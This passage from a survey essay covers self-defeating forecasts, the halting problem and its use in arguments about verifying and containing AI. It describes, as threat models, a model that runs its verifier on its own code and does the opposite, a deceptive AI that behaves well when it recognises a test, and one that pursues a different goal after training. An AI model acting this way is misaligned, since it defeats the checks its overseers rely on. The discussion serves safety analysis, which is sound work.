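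Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks the paradox shows only that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove the prediction. Part of Ismael's analysis is similar. If every route from the data to the outcome passes through the forecast, no amount of data lets the forecaster account for the forecast's own effect in advance. This is the useful part for predicting a machine, because an engineer needs the machine's wiring diagram, not the state of the universe, and the dispute about laws doesn't affect whether the diagram is correct.

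### Published forecasts that come true

*Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, recounts the economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that any forecast published with authority would change the economy it described. In a standard example, an economist predicts a wheat glut and low prices, farmers who believe the forecast plant something else, and the glut never comes. Similarly, a forecast of heavy traffic can prove wrong because drivers who believe it avoid the road.

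In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecaster can often allow for people's reaction to the forecast. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, sets out the assumptions. The quantity being forecast must lie between two finite limits, and the outcome must be a continuous function of the published forecast, so a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Under these conditions, at least one forecast comes true after people react to it.

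Suppose that a candidate's share of the vote depends on the published forecast p as follows:

f(p) = 0.4 + 0.3p

Some voters like to back a winner, so each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.3 points to the result. If a pollster publishes 50 percent, the candidate gets 55 percent. If the pollster publishes 60 percent, the candidate gets 58 percent. To find the forecast that comes true, set the result equal to the forecast:

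p = 0.4 + 0.3p, so 0.7p = 0.4 and p ≈ 0.571

A published forecast of 57.1 percent produces a result of 57.1 percent.

A graph is enough to prove the general case for a single quantity. It plots the result against the forecast, both on a scale from 0 to 1, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. At a forecast of 0 the result cannot be below the diagonal, and at a forecast of 1 the result cannot be above it. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Grunberg and Modigliani used, extends this to several quantities that influence one another.

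The proof shows that a correct forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it. A pollster who didn't know the formula could publish 50 percent, then use each election's result as the forecast for the next. If voters kept reacting in the same way, the forecasts would be 50, 55, 56.5, 56.95 and 57.09 percent. Each error is 30 percent of the previous one because the slope of f is 0.3. The slope of the logistic map governs errors near its fixed point in the same way.

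The method fails when people react more strongly to the forecast. Suppose half of all drivers use a bridge when the forecast is 50 percent, and each extra point in the forecast lowers that share by 1.5 points, within limits of 5 and 95 percent. A forecast of 50 percent would come true. But a forecaster who starts at 52 percent and keeps using the resulting share as the next forecast gets 47, then 54.5, then 43.25, and eventually alternates between 5 and 95 percent. Someone who knows how drivers react can solve the equation instead, and Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the forecaster does know this.

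### Reactions that jump

Continuity often fails where people use forecasts to make decisions. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success is below a threshold. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that in a group of similar students 70 percent graduate with help and 30 percent without it, and that the counsellors help everyone whose forecast is 50 percent or lower:

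f(p) = 0.7 if p ≤ 0.5, and f(p) = 0.3 if p > 0.5

No forecast comes true for these students. If the school's software gives them a 30 percent chance of graduating, they get help and 70 percent graduate. If it gives them a 70 percent chance, they get no help and 30 percent graduate. The graph of graduation rate against forecast jumps from above the diagonal, where the two would be equal, to below it without touching it. By trying to help, the counsellors have created a system much like the lamp.

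Harel argues that jumps are common enough that the 1954 theorem does not apply in many cases. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can only be a multiple of 10 percent. Newspapers round their forecasts, and voters would hardly distinguish 42.8752 percent from 43 percent. Shops charge $39.99 because many customers balk at $40, so demand may drop abruptly at that price.

These examples show only that the theorem doesn't apply, and Harel acknowledges that correct forecasts may still be possible. The jumps often have little effect. With ten voters and the reaction f(p) = 0.4 + 0.3p, a forecast of 60 percent leads to a result of 58 percent, which rounds to six votes out of ten, so the forecast comes true. A reaction that only rises with the forecast has a fixed point however much it jumps, because its graph can skip the diagonal only by jumping downwards. If every jump is small, some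 forecast misses by no more than the size of a jump. In a national election, where one vote changes the share by less than a millionth, nobody would notice such an error, but in the school example the jump is 40 points.

Harel also discusses reactions that nobody can predict. For example, astronomers might announce that an asteroid will hit the Earth, and an engineer might then invent a way to deflect it. No forecaster can solve for a fixed point without knowing the reaction. However, people also invent things when no forecast has prompted them, so this difficulty is not limited to self-defeating forecasts.

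Some people may try to make a forecast fail. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show a coin first, and did not think it important in practice. Harel disagrees and suggests that companies subject to a price cap may produce less than the government predicted to cause a shortage that discredits the cap. This would explain some of the shortages that follow price controls, but Harel concedes that it is hard to verify because the companies would hide what they were doing.

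### Accurate on average

Perdomo's paper proves a much more general result than the 1954 theorem. A forecaster can always learn to make accurate predictions efficiently, even if the reaction to them is discontinuous and the forecaster doesn't know what it is. This is consistent with the school example, where every forecast is wrong, because the paper's definition of "accurate" doesn't require each forecast to be right.

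Perdomo's forecaster sees some facts x about a person, publishes a forecast p, and then observes an outcome y, all outcomes lying between 0 and 1. The outcome may depend on x and p in any way at all. To judge the forecasts, one chooses a collection of tests. Each test c gives every case a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on x and p. The forecasts are accurate to within ε if, for every test in the collection,

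|average of c(x, p)·(y − p)| ≤ ε

A test that gives every case a weight of 1 checks whether the average forecast equals the average outcome. A test that gives a weight of 1 to girls and 0 to boys checks the same thing for girls. Other tests might give more weight to cases with higher forecasts. Perdomo calls forecasts that pass all the tests performatively multicalibrated.

One method that achieves this keeps a record of all past errors. For each new case, it adds up these errors for a possible forecast p, giving more weight to those from similar cases and similar forecasts. It predicts the p at which this sum is zero. If the sum never reaches zero, it predicts 0 or 1, depending on the direction of the past errors. Whatever the outcome, the new error then does not reinforce the old ones, so errors in any tested group cannot keep accumulating. After n rounds, the finished forecaster randomly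 picks one of the n rules used so far and applies it to the next case.

For 100 tests and 99 percent confidence, Perdomo's formula guarantees an error of at most about 0.22 after 10,000 rounds and about 0.022 after a million. It assumes that the tests vary continuously with the forecast, and that people with the same characteristics keep reacting to the same forecast in the same way.

At the school, a forecaster could satisfy this definition by tossing a coin for each student and publishing either 50 percent or 50.1 percent. Students given 50 percent get help, and 70 percent of them graduate, while students given 50.1 percent get no help, and 30 percent of them graduate. Half of all students graduate, and the average forecast is 50.05 percent. Each forecast is wrong by about 20 points, but the errors cancel in every test that treats 50 and 50.1 percent almost alike. A test that separated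 the two groups would reveal the errors, but no method could pass it, because no single forecast is correct here. A forecaster who had to give a probability that the lamp would light up could likewise stay near 50 percent and be accurate in this sense, even though every definite prediction would still be wrong.

Accurate forecasts of this kind may also be undesirable. The coin toss denies help to half the students, so half of them graduate. A forecast of 50 percent for everyone would be less accurate but raise the graduation rate to 70 percent.

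Perdomo gives a related example, an event that happens with probability p + 0.01 when the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 when it is higher. A forecaster who mixes forecasts of 0.5 and very slightly more is accurate by the definition above. But the event then happens about half the time, and nobody can tell from the forecasts when it will. Their average squared error is 0.25, about the worst possible for any single forecast. A forecaster who always says 0 makes the event happen only 1 percent of the time, which reduces the squared error to 0.01.

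Always forecasting 1 gives the same low error, because the event then happens 99 percent of the time. If the event is a heart attack, the two forecasts have equal error but very different consequences for patients. Rewarding a forecaster only for small errors therefore rewards it for making people predictable, whether the outcome is good or bad for them. Perdomo argues that the measure of success should also reflect which outcomes people want.

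### Forecasting a neural network

A language model can behave like the lamp if its prompt states a forecast of its answer, A or B, and instructs it to give the other letter. If the model follows the instruction, whichever forecast the prompt states will be wrong.

A tester can still predict the answer by running a copy of the model with the same weights, the same prompt and, if the temperature is above zero, the same random numbers. The copy's prompt must include the forecast that the original will see, because the forecast affects the answer. The copy answers B when the prompt forecasts A, and A when it forecasts B. The tester can therefore predict the model's answer to either prompt, but can't write a prompt that contains a correct forecast.

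Keeping the forecast out of the prompt removes the difficulty, unless the model can work out the forecast itself. An AI agent that had obtained its own weights, the tester's program and enough computing power could, like Scriven's chooser, calculate the forecast and then act against it. Testers can prevent this by withholding any one of the three, or by allowing too little time for the calculation. This is the same kind of precaution as blocking the path in the quantum experiment, and it takes much less effort than making the model simpler.

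The theorems about published forecasts become relevant if the forecast is a probability, such as a prompt saying there is a 57 percent chance that the model will answer A. The model reads this number as text, so its reaction is defined only for numbers that can be written in the prompt, and 49 and 50 percent may produce very different behaviour. Suppose a model is told to choose A whenever the forecast is below 50 percent, and B otherwise. If it obeys, the probability of A drops from 100 percent to 0 when the forecast reaches 50 percent, and no forecast matches the resulting probability. Grunberg and Modigliani's continuity condition may therefore fail. Perdomo's conditions are easier to meet, because the outcome is 0 or 1 and a model with fixed weights reacts to the same prompt with the same probabilities each time. A forecaster could learn to make predictions that are accurate on average,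 but they would have the same weakness as in the school example.

A model can also forecast its own output. Ismael describes an imaginary oracle that must say whether the answer it is about to display is "no". As with Wolpert's theorem, neither "yes" nor "no" can be correct. If the oracle is instead asked what answer it is about to display, any answer is correct. Similarly, a language model can correctly name the first word of its reply without knowing anything about itself. Neither its success on this question nor its failure on the first would be evidence of how well it knows itself.

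To test whether a model can predict itself, a tester has to keep the forecast from influencing the answer. The model says in one conversation how it would respond to a question, then receives that question in a new conversation that does not contain the forecast. The paradox cannot arise in this setup, so any mistakes have ordinary causes, such as too little computation. Each pass through the network's layers performs a limited amount of calculation, so a model that has to predict in a single token where a thousand tokens of reasoning would lead cannot work through that reasoning first. It can predict the result reliably only if there is a shorter route to the same answer.

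## The halting problem and the program that checks other programs for safety

Under Turing's halting theorem, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop. For any proposed checker, someone can write a program that does the opposite of what the checker predicts, like a lamp that does the opposite of every announced forecast. Several arguments about AI replace "stop" with "harm people" or "act against its makers' wishes" and keep the rest of the proof.

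### A program that does the opposite

Strachey (1965), in *An impossible program*, a letter to a computing journal, recalled hearing the proof from Turing in a railway carriage twelve years earlier. In its usual form, it begins by supposing that somebody has written a perfect checker. The checker receives the text of any program and any input for it, always finishes, and correctly answers either "stops" or "runs forever". With this checker one could write another program, D, which receives the text of a program P and takes two steps:

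1. Ask the checker what P does when its input is P's own text.
2. If the answer is "stops", go round an empty loop forever. If the answer is "runs forever", stop.

A program can take its own text as input, just as a word counter can count the words in its own source code. When D runs on its own text, the checker has to determine in step 1 whether D will stop. If the checker outputs "stops", D enters the loop and never stops. If it outputs "runs forever", D stops. Both answers are wrong, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

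Several readers disputed Strachey's version, as the blogger egdaylight recounts, but the theorem is not in doubt. *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem* (Boyer and Moore, 1982) describes how a computer program proved it. Boyer and Moore (not the Moore who studied particles and mirrors) suggested definitions and intermediate steps, and the program checked the reasoning. A computer can therefore prove a fact about all programs, even though no computer can answer every question about each of them.

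The proof constructs a different D for each checker. Another checker could give the right answer about this D, just as a second forecaster can correctly predict a system that contradicts the first one's forecast. But that checker would fail on the D constructed for it.

The theorem only rules out a checker that gives a definite, correct answer for every program. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" avoids the contradiction. For example, a checker could run each program for a million steps, answer "stops" if the program has stopped by then, and otherwise answer "don't know". It would never be wrong. Better checkers also recognise many kinds of endless loop.

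It is also easier to confirm that a program stops than that it runs forever. If it stops, running it for long enough will show this, but no amount of running will show that it never stops. Confirming that a program is safe is usually like confirming that it runs forever. One harmful act proves that it is unsafe, but a program that has done no harm so far may still do some later.

### Rice's theorem and Gödel's theorem

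In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to properties of a program's input-output behaviour, meaning which output, if any, the program gives for each input. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No algorithm can always tell whether a program accepts exactly one password. If Q is a program that does, then for any machine T and input I, one can write a new program that receives a password, runs T on I, and then does whatever Q would do with the password. The new program accepts exactly one password if T stops, and none if T never stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program accepts exactly one password could therefore tell whether any machine stops on any input, which is impossible. The same construction works for other properties, with "yes"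 and "no" swapped where necessary.

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. For example, anyone can check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines. People can therefore limit themselves to programs written under rules that guarantee good behaviour, and check that each program follows those rules.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem, from 1931, states that every consistent formal system that allows a certain amount of arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*. A second theorem states that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

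Gödel turned formulas into numbers, so that statements about numbers could also be about formulas. In an example from Prokopenko and colleagues, the symbol 0 has the code 1 and the symbol = has the code 5, so the formula 0 = 0 becomes 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2,430. Factorising 2,430 recovers the formula. With a code like this, Gödel constructed an arithmetical sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system". If the system proves only true statements, it cannot prove this one, because a proof would make it false. The sentence is therefore true, so the system cannot disprove it either.

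The halting theorem leads to a similar result. The statement "machine T never stops on input I" can be written as a statement about numbers. Suppose that a formal system proved only true statements and settled every statement of this kind. A program could then go through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found one showing that T stops on I or one showing that it doesn't. This program would be a perfect checker, which cannot exist. Therefore, any formal system that proves only true statements must leave unsettled whether some machine stops on some input. A stronger system may settle that case, so neither theorem identifies a program about which nobody can ever prove anything.

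Prokopenko and colleagues compared these proofs with one for systems like the Game of Life, and found that all of them rely on treating programs as data, unlimited memory and negation. The program D reads its own text, just as Gödel's sentence refers to its own number. D also needs enough memory to run the checker, and it does the opposite of what the checker predicts. One Game of Life can run inside another, because blocks of 2,048 by 2,048 squares can each act as a single square.

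### Run any program, then do harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies the halting theorem to AI safety. The paper assumes the best case, in which somebody has defined exactly what counts as harming humans. A checker has to decide whether a given program would harm anyone in a given state of the world. A controller then blocks the program if the checker finds that it would, and otherwise lets it run.

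To show that this checker cannot exist, they take any machine T and input I, and write a program with two instructions:

1. Run T on I.
2. Harm humans.

T has no connection to the outside world, so it cannot do harm while it runs. The program therefore does harm if and only if T stops. A checker that was right about every program of this form would solve the halting problem.

The result depends on requiring the controller to be exact. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A controller that blocked every program containing the second instruction would prevent all the harm in this example. It would sometimes block a harmless program, one that would have run T forever, but nothing would be lost by blocking it.

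Melo and colleagues build the contradiction into the AI itself. They assume a judge, a program that correctly decides whether any given output is acceptable for a given input, and a verifier, which reads a model's code and reports whether the judge would accept all of the model's outputs. An adversarial model can behave normally on nearly every input, but on one input it runs the verifier on its own code, which it can copy from the computer's memory. It then gives an unacceptable output if the verifier reports that it is aligned, and an acceptable one if the verifier reports that it is misaligned.

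As with an agent that defies a forecast, testers can prevent this by withholding the verifier's code or the time to run it. More simply, a deceptive AI might behave well whenever it recognised a test. That is a serious worry, but it doesn't depend on the halting theorem, and a verifier that could read the AI's code well enough might detect the deception.

### All programs or one program

CSER compares the difference between arbitrary and particular programs to one in mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict, and researchers have proved that a complete operating system works as specified.

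Rice's theorem allows proofs about particular programs. Engineers can prove that a calculator adds correctly, even though no algorithm can tell for every program whether it adds. Such an algorithm would have to handle a program that receives two whole numbers a and b, runs some machine T for a steps, and outputs a + b if T is still running or a + b − 1 if T has stopped. This program adds correctly for all inputs exactly when T never stops, so the algorithm would have to solve the halting problem. Engineers can prove that their calculator works because they design it to be explainable, rather than starting with an arbitrary program.

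The adding program also helps us judge an objection by Fox. Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem too, but Fox points out that the theorem covers only a program's outputs, and people may also care about how the program computes them. For example, a machine that took a year to answer each question might not count as intelligent, and a contained machine should not leave secrets in its memory where others could read them. Rice's theorem does not apply to requirements like these, so Fox concludes that nobody has shown that containment is undecidable.

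Fox is right about the scope of the theorem, but requiring a program to be fast does not make safety decidable. The adding program always finishes, after little more than a steps of T, and it is still undecidable whether such a program always adds correctly. Replacing the wrong sum with a harmful output makes it undecidable whether the program ever does harm. The question becomes decidable if the time limit is the same for inputs of every length, because the program can then read only a limited amount of any input, and a checker can try every possibility.

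CSER also claims that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. That may be so, but programs that are extremely hard to analyse can arise without it. For example, a simple program can take a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until it reaches 1. As of 2026, nobody has proved that this program stops for every starting number.

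Alfonseca and colleagues give a similar example with very small Turing machines. One machine with five working states and two symbols, discovered in 1989, runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. When they wrote, nobody had proved whether about 40 other five-state machines ever stop. An online collaboration settled the remaining cases in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, confirming that no five-state machine runs longer than this one before stopping. But one six-state machine takes more than 10^36,534 steps to stop, so nobody could discover that it stops just by running it.

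AI programs are vastly larger than these machines, so even if a proof of safety exists for a particular program, there is no assurance that anyone can find it. CSER accepts that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice, and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

### Building from parts already proved safe

Melo and colleagues propose building systems so that the hard cases never arise. Engineers would start with a few operations that provably have some desired property, then combine them only in ways that preserve it. An ordinary neural network, for instance, always halts because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, and each of them finishes. If its inputs are L bits long, one could in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and show every output to the judge. This is hopeless in practice, since a message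 of 125 letters takes 1,000 bits, which allows about 10^301 inputs.

An easier method is for the judge to check each output as the model produces it. If the judge rejects an output, the software replaces it with one that the judge accepts. This works for any model that always finishes, even one that nobody understands. A chess program that chooses only from a list of legal moves has the same kind of guarantee.

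The guarantee depends on how well the judge recognises harm. A program can recognise every illegal chess move because the rules are precise, but nobody has written one that recognises every harmful output. Melo and colleagues accept that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. A judge that looks at one output at a time might also miss harm spread over several. For example, one answer might explain how to buy a chemical and another how to use it, and each might be harmless without the other. Two programs that are each harmless may therefore be dangerous together, even though two programs that each finish will also finish when run one after the other.

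Loops can also break a guarantee. A language model normally stops writing when it produces a special end marker, but it might never produce one, so the software cuts it off after a fixed number of tokens. An agent program that keeps calling the model could still run forever, even though each call finishes. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They argue that once a system is certain to stop, its other properties become decidable too. The adding program is a counterexample if inputs can have any length, but the claim is correct if input length also has a fixed limit.

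### Can anyone certify an AI?

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) considers three goals for a verifier: never approving a misaligned system, never rejecting an aligned one, and finishing in a reasonable time. Agarwal argues that a verifier can achieve any two of these, but not all three if the system has to behave well on an unlimited range of inputs. Exhaustive solvers are too slow. Faster calculations prove a property only for a limited range of inputs. Current evaluations of AI, such as benchmarks and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, may let a misaligned system pass.

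Agarwal notes that undecidability doesn't strictly apply to current language models, because they have a fixed context length and limited numerical precision. For these models, the relevant result is that checking a network's properties is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every network. This result is also about networks in general, so it doesn't rule out a quick proof about a particular one.

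A separate argument is that any finite set of tests leaves gaps between the tested inputs, where programs can differ without the tester noticing. Suppose a program takes a number between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if the number is above some threshold, and counts as aligned if that threshold is at most 0.05. Programs with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave differently only on inputs between those values, so a tester who tries no number in that range cannot tell the aligned program from the misaligned one.

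This is a good reason not to treat test results as proof. But someone who reads the threshold in the program can settle the question at once, so the argument applies to verifiers that can only try inputs, although Agarwal presents it as a limit on all fast verifiers.

Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region of inputs, then used a verification method that calculates a minimum output for a whole area from the network's weights. The method proved the property for an area covering 49 percent of the square, without testing each of the infinitely many points in it. For the whole square, the calculated minimum was only 0.0002, so the proof failed. The network may never produce an output that low, because the method tends to underestimate the minimum. However, the network reached only 95 percent accuracy on a grid of test points, so some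 of the failure may reflect real mistakes.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* makes a more ambitious argument, partly in reply to Melo and colleagues. It uses Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether the statement is true in all finite structures. A finite structure can be the complete record of a computation that stops. So for any machine T, one can write a statement that is true in some finite structure exactly if T stops.

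The paper accepts that one can, in principle, check a single finite computer, but it focuses on an AI that keeps modifying itself and could become any of an unlimited number of finite systems. It applies Rice's theorem to the modifications and concludes that no algorithm can always tell whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. Adding a second AI as a supervisor would not help, because someone would then have to verify the supervisor.

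Here, too, a checker can avoid the problem by rejecting doubtful cases. Suppose a chess program keeps rewriting the part that evaluates positions but cannot alter the final step, which chooses from the list of legal moves. Its play may change unpredictably, but it will never make an illegal move. More generally, an AI could install only changes proven to preserve some safety property.

The paper describes measures like these as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. That is fair, but the theorems don't show how large the sacrifice would be. That depends on how many useful changes lack a proof, and Gödel's second theorem suggests that some will. If an AI approved a successor because the successor would act only on proofs, the AI would have to trust those proofs. But the AI cannot prove that its own reasoning is consistent, let alone that a more powerful system's reasoning is.

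### If a general AI can run any program

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the objection that engineers study particular programs. They note that formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its specification, works only for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not work under such restrictions. They assume that it must be able to simulate any Turing machine and that at least one of its available operations harms humans. Checking the AI would then mean checking every program it might run.

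CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. It adds that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, yet nobody calls people unpredictable in principle for that reason. People choose which calculations to do, and an AI would presumably choose programs likely to finish and help with its task. The first answer is weaker now that people routinely let AI agents write and run their own code.

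However, a system can run any program without letting that program determine everything the system does. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues relies on this, where running T is harmless, whatever T is, because T is isolated from the outside world. All the harm comes from the second instruction. An AI could run unknown programs in the same kind of isolation, stop them after a set time, and check the results before acting on them.

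This leaves the problem of checking the results. If the AI can respond to them with any action, we again need a judge that can recognise harm. If the AI can take only certain actions, a proof can cover all of them without anyone knowing what the isolated program will calculate. An operating system can similarly prevent one program from reading another's memory, whatever the two programs do. The theorem is therefore a serious obstacle for an AI with unrestricted actions. Whether an AI needs such freedom to be useful is an engineering question, and Alfonseca and colleagues assume the answer without proving it.

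### Effects that return from the environment

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry's argument would apply even to a verified program, because it concerns effects outside the computer. They consider an AI that can maintain and reproduce its own hardware without people. To control its effects, the AI would have to sense what was happening, simulate what would follow, compare this with what people need, and make corrections. They argue that it could do this for only a tiny fraction of its effects.

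Natural selection, by contrast, can act on any effect that helps a component survive or multiply, even if nobody is monitoring it. Over time, components that change their surroundings in ways that favor their own survival would become more common. Electronic hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than the human body and does not need oxygen. Ellen and Landry conclude that self-sufficient machines would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, and that no method of control could prevent this.

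One critic replied that whether control succeeds seems to depend on the particular AI and its world, and that simple worlds where it succeeds are easy to describe. Ellen and Landry answer that selection acts on far more effects than a controller can track. But a controller often needs to track very few. An operator can hold the chaotic logistic map near 0.75 by measuring a single number. A controller protecting people could monitor temperature and oxygen directly, without following every cause that might change them.

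Selection also needs differences that pass from one generation to the next. Computers can check copied designs for errors, which could make accidental changes extremely rare. Ellen and Landry don't estimate how fast harmful changes would accumulate or how fast a controller could correct them. Without these rates, their argument shows how control could fail, but not that it must. They do identify a limit of formal verification, which can prove only properties that somebody thought to specify.

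### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

Yampolskiy argues that predicting every decision of a superintelligence would take equal intelligence. This argument works best for people without tools. Someone with a copy of a chess program can run it to see its next move, even if they couldn't find that move themselves. The argument also doesn't rule out predicting some decisions, such as recapturing a queen when there is no other sensible move.

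Someone who cannot predict a program's moves can still be very confident about the result. A beginner who plays against a top chess program has little idea where its pieces will be in ten moves, but can be almost certain that it will win. The beginner only needs to know that the program plays to win and is very good at it, and the prediction becomes safer as the program gets stronger. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". A related idea, called Vinge's Principle after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is that people who design an agent smarter than themselves have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will do.

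Knowing the outcome is less reassuring outside chess. The rules of chess exclude any way of winning that would injure the opponent, but an AI in the real world has many more ways to reach its goal. Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe. Alfonseca and colleagues describe the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligence told to maximise happiness. It concludes that destroying all life on Earth and running fast computer simulations of happy thoughts would be more efficient. Someone might have correctly predicted that it would achieve its goal and still not have foreseen the catastrophe.

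The chess prediction also depends on knowing the program's goal, which Deep Blue's developers wrote into it. A neural network's developers instead reward certain behaviour during training, and as Melo and colleagues note, a large enough model might pursue the intended goal in training and a different one afterwards. In that case, greater ability would make predictions of the outcome less reliable, because the model would be better at achieving something people had not expected.

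## Physical systems that compute, with and without noise

Moore's particle runs a program by bouncing between mirrors, with the data stored in the digits of its position. Some questions about its future motion are therefore undecidable, like the question of whether a program will stop. The state of a neural network also consists of numbers, so it matters how many digits a real system can use.

### A tape stored in a position

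If every square of a Turing machine's tape holds a 0 or a 1, the tape can be written as two decimals. The digits of the first are the symbols from the square under the machine's head rightwards, and the digits of the second are the symbols to the left of the head, nearest first. If the first sequence is 1, 1, 0, 1 and the second is 0, 0, 1, with 0s everywhere else, the numbers are 0.1101 and 0.001. If the machine changes the symbol under its head to 0 and moves one square to the right, they become 0.101 and 0.0001. Apart from changing the symbol, this step multiplies the first number by ten, drops its leading digit, and divides the second number by ten.

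Moore used binary digits and made the two numbers the coordinates of the point where a particle crosses a horizontal surface on its way up. Mirrors then send the particle around to cross the surface upward again, at the point that encodes the next tape. Pairs of parabolic mirrors do the stretching. Parallel paths that hit one parabola all pass through its focus, and a second parabola with the same focus makes them parallel again, but further apart or closer together. Moore also stored the machine's internal state in the digits, so the surface divides into a finite number of blocks, one for each combination of state and nearby symbols. Each block needs its own set of mirrors.

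When the machine stops, the particle lands in a particular block, so asking whether it will ever land there is equivalent to asking whether the machine will stop. If the tape contains finitely many 1s, the coordinates have finitely many digits, so a forecaster can know the starting point exactly and calculate any given bounce, including the millionth. But a particle that has not reached the block by then may still reach it later, and no algorithm can determine for every starting point whether it will. Moore showed that it is also undecidable whether the particle will eventually repeat its path, and whether a system of this kind is chaotic.

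These systems can be undecidable without being chaotic. A Turing machine's head moves back and forth, so a later step often undoes the stretching of an earlier one. In an example that Moore simulated, the number of error doublings grew roughly as the square root of the number of steps, so the average rate of doubling per step, the Lyapunov exponent, tends to zero.

*Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) remarks that Moore only outlined the physical design, and not very precisely. In *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, Miranda and Ramos (2025) work out a simpler one in full, using only one particle on a flat table with fixed walls. Moore had argued that systems with so few dimensions might be too simple for universal computation. A single number encodes the Turing machine's whole tape, and the position of the head determines which of a row of ever smaller intervals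 contains that number. Parabolic walls move the particle from one interval to the next. A symbol is read when the particle hits a wall made of straight facets, which tilt one way where the digit stands for 0 and the other way where it stands for 1, sending the particle into a different corridor for each symbol.

This wall has infinitely many facets. If the line that encodes the tape is a metre long, the facets for reading the tenth square to the right of the start are about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ m wide, narrower than a proton.

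Miranda and Ramos also had to exclude tables that give the right answer without computing it. Someone who already knew whether a machine would stop could build a table that simply sent the particle to the right place. They therefore require the particle to pass through a separate checkpoint for every step of the computation, and every encoded point to have an exact, finite description.

Researchers disagree about whether results like these matter outside mathematics. In Quanta Magazine, David Wolpert calls them profound but thinks they have "no implications for humans", because nobody can place a ball with infinite precision. Moore calls it "sort of solipsistic" to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite, and other physicists answer that science needs theories that involve infinity because they approximate real things very well. Climate models, for example, treat seawater as perfectly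 smooth because nobody could track its molecules individually. This works for questions whose answers don't depend on the finest details. But the fate of Moore's particle depends on digits arbitrarily far to the right in its starting position, and the undecidability comes from those digits, so the approximation fails here.

### Cellular automata and the missing shortcut

Some cellular automata, such as the Game of Life, can compute without storing anything in distant digits. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each with one of a few values. The cells all change together, according to their neighbours' values. In the simplest kind, the cells form a single row and each is 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its current value and those of the cells on either side. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Stephen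 Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

Under rule 110, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 stays 1 unless both its neighbours are 1. A row with a single 1 develops like this:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0000001 |
| 1 | 0000011 |
| 2 | 0000111 |
| 3 | 0001101 |
| 4 | 0011111 |
| 5 | 0110001 |
| 6 | 1110011 |

Rule 110 is Turing-complete if the row is infinitely long. Matthew Cook proved this using patterns that travel along the row and compute by colliding. So no algorithm can tell, for every starting row, whether a given pattern will ever appear.

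Wolfram suggested more broadly that most rules that produce complicated behaviour are computationally irreducible, so the only way to find the millionth row is to calculate all the rows before it. He also proposed that irreducible systems in nature are why scientists find complex systems so hard to model.

A rule is irreducible if no shortcut works for all starting rows. Complicated behaviour is not enough to establish this. Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and a random starting row keeps looking random. Yet after 1,024 steps, a cell is 1 if and only if exactly one of the cells 1,024 places to its left and right was 1 at the start, so there is no need to compute the steps in between. Even an irreducible rule can have easy cases. Under rule 110, for instance, a row of 0s never changes.

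### Predictable features of irreducible systems

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that Wolfram's claim would be a reason for physicists to give up on solvable models and just run simulations only if they wanted to predict every detail. They looked for simpler rules that describe an automaton at a coarser scale. Their method groups the cells into blocks of N and replaces each block with a single symbol, deliberately losing information. A coarse rule works if running the original automaton for N steps and then replacing the blocks always gives the same result as replacing the blocks first and running the coarse rule for one step.

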